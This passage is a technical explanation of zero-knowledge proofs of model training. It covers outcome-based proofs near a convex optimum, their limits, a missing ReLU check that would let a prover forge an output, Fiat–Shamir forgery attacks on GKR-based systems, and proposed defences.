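A prover can avoid the computation needed to prove every training step by proving something about the finished model instead. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, CCS 2025) gives a proof that the model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. The method applies to convex problems, where the loss has a single lowest value that can serve as the reference.

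A standard fact about such problems shows why this can be cheap. If the loss $L$ curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, then the distance from any weights $w$ to the optimum $w^*$ satisfies

$$\|w - w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{\mu}$$

For the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$, the curvature is 1 everywhere. At $w = 3.01$ the gradient is 0.01, so the optimum is at most 0.01 away. Computing one gradient over the whole dataset is enough to establish this, however many steps training took.

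Tan and colleagues also worried that a prover could carry out the computation honestly but choose the randomness to suit himself. A prover who can choose his seed can train many models, keep the one with the bias he wants, and prove every step of that run. Choosing the seed gains him much less if every acceptable model has to lie near the same optimum.

However, this approach does not prove that training took place. A stolen copy is as close to the optimum as the original, so a thief with the data could prove its quality immediately. The method also doesn't work for deep networks, which have no single known optimum to measure from. Garg and colleagues had raised related objections to an earlier proof for linear regression, which certified only that the final model was accurate. They pointed out that real training often stops short of the optimum, and that rules on privacy or fairness may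 concern the training procedure itself. For example, a regulator might want to know that the trainer added the required noise at every step, which can't be determined from the final weights.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes an outcome-based approach to language models. Its proof certifies the value of a stated objective, such as the loss, for committed weights on public text sequences. The computation required does not depend on the length of the training run. This may be useful to a customer who paid for a model of a certain quality, but a thief's copy would get the same score as the owner's model.

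### Assumptions, mistakes and the Fiat–Shamir transform

A soundness theorem holds only if its assumptions do. The commitments in zkDL, for example, are secure only if nobody can efficiently compute discrete logarithms, which a large quantum computer could do. Garg and colleagues instead rely on hash functions, which are thought to be safer against quantum computers.

The theorem also applies to the protocol as written, and a program may omit part of it. In the equations for ReLU, the prover has to show that $Z'$ is not negative. If a programmer forgot this check, a prover with $Z = -3$ could supply $Z' = -3$ and $S = 1$. All three equations would hold, but the output would be −3 instead of zero. Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the mistake, because honest proofs would still pass.

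A more surprising weakness concerns the Fiat–Shamir transform. The usual security argument uses the random oracle model, which treats the hash as a perfectly random function. A real hash function is a short public program, and researchers had long known of protocols, all specially designed to fail, that are secure in this model but insecure with any real hash.

In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that the problem also affects a standard proof system based on GKR, a method that applies the sumcheck protocol to a computation layer by layer. For any choice of hash function, they could construct a computation for which the system accepts a proof of a false result. The computation itself calculates the hash that will later serve as the random challenge, which lets the forger prepare for that challenge. They also showed how to rewrite any program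 so that it still does the same job, but the forger can produce an accepted proof of any output they choose.

Kaizen belongs to the same family of GKR-style systems, but its proofs are not necessarily forgeable, because the forger in the 2025 attack chooses the program, and in a proof of training the verifier can insist on a standard one. Nobody has published a version of the attack against a proof of training. Still, a verifier should not accept a training program from the prover just because it computes the right function, since such a program may allow forged proofs.

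One response is to use a hash function too complex for the proved program to compute. This is hard to combine with recursion because a recursive proof has to check the previous proof, which normally includes computing the hash. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat–Shamir Transformation*, propose adding a specially designed proof-of-work to each challenge. They prove in an idealised model that this stops the known type of attack, though a new type might still succeed.

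A court could also avoid the transform by choosing the random numbers itself while the prover answers. The proof would then convince only those who trusted the court's choices, which may be enough to settle one dispute. This approach would not produce a recursive proof that anybody could check years later.
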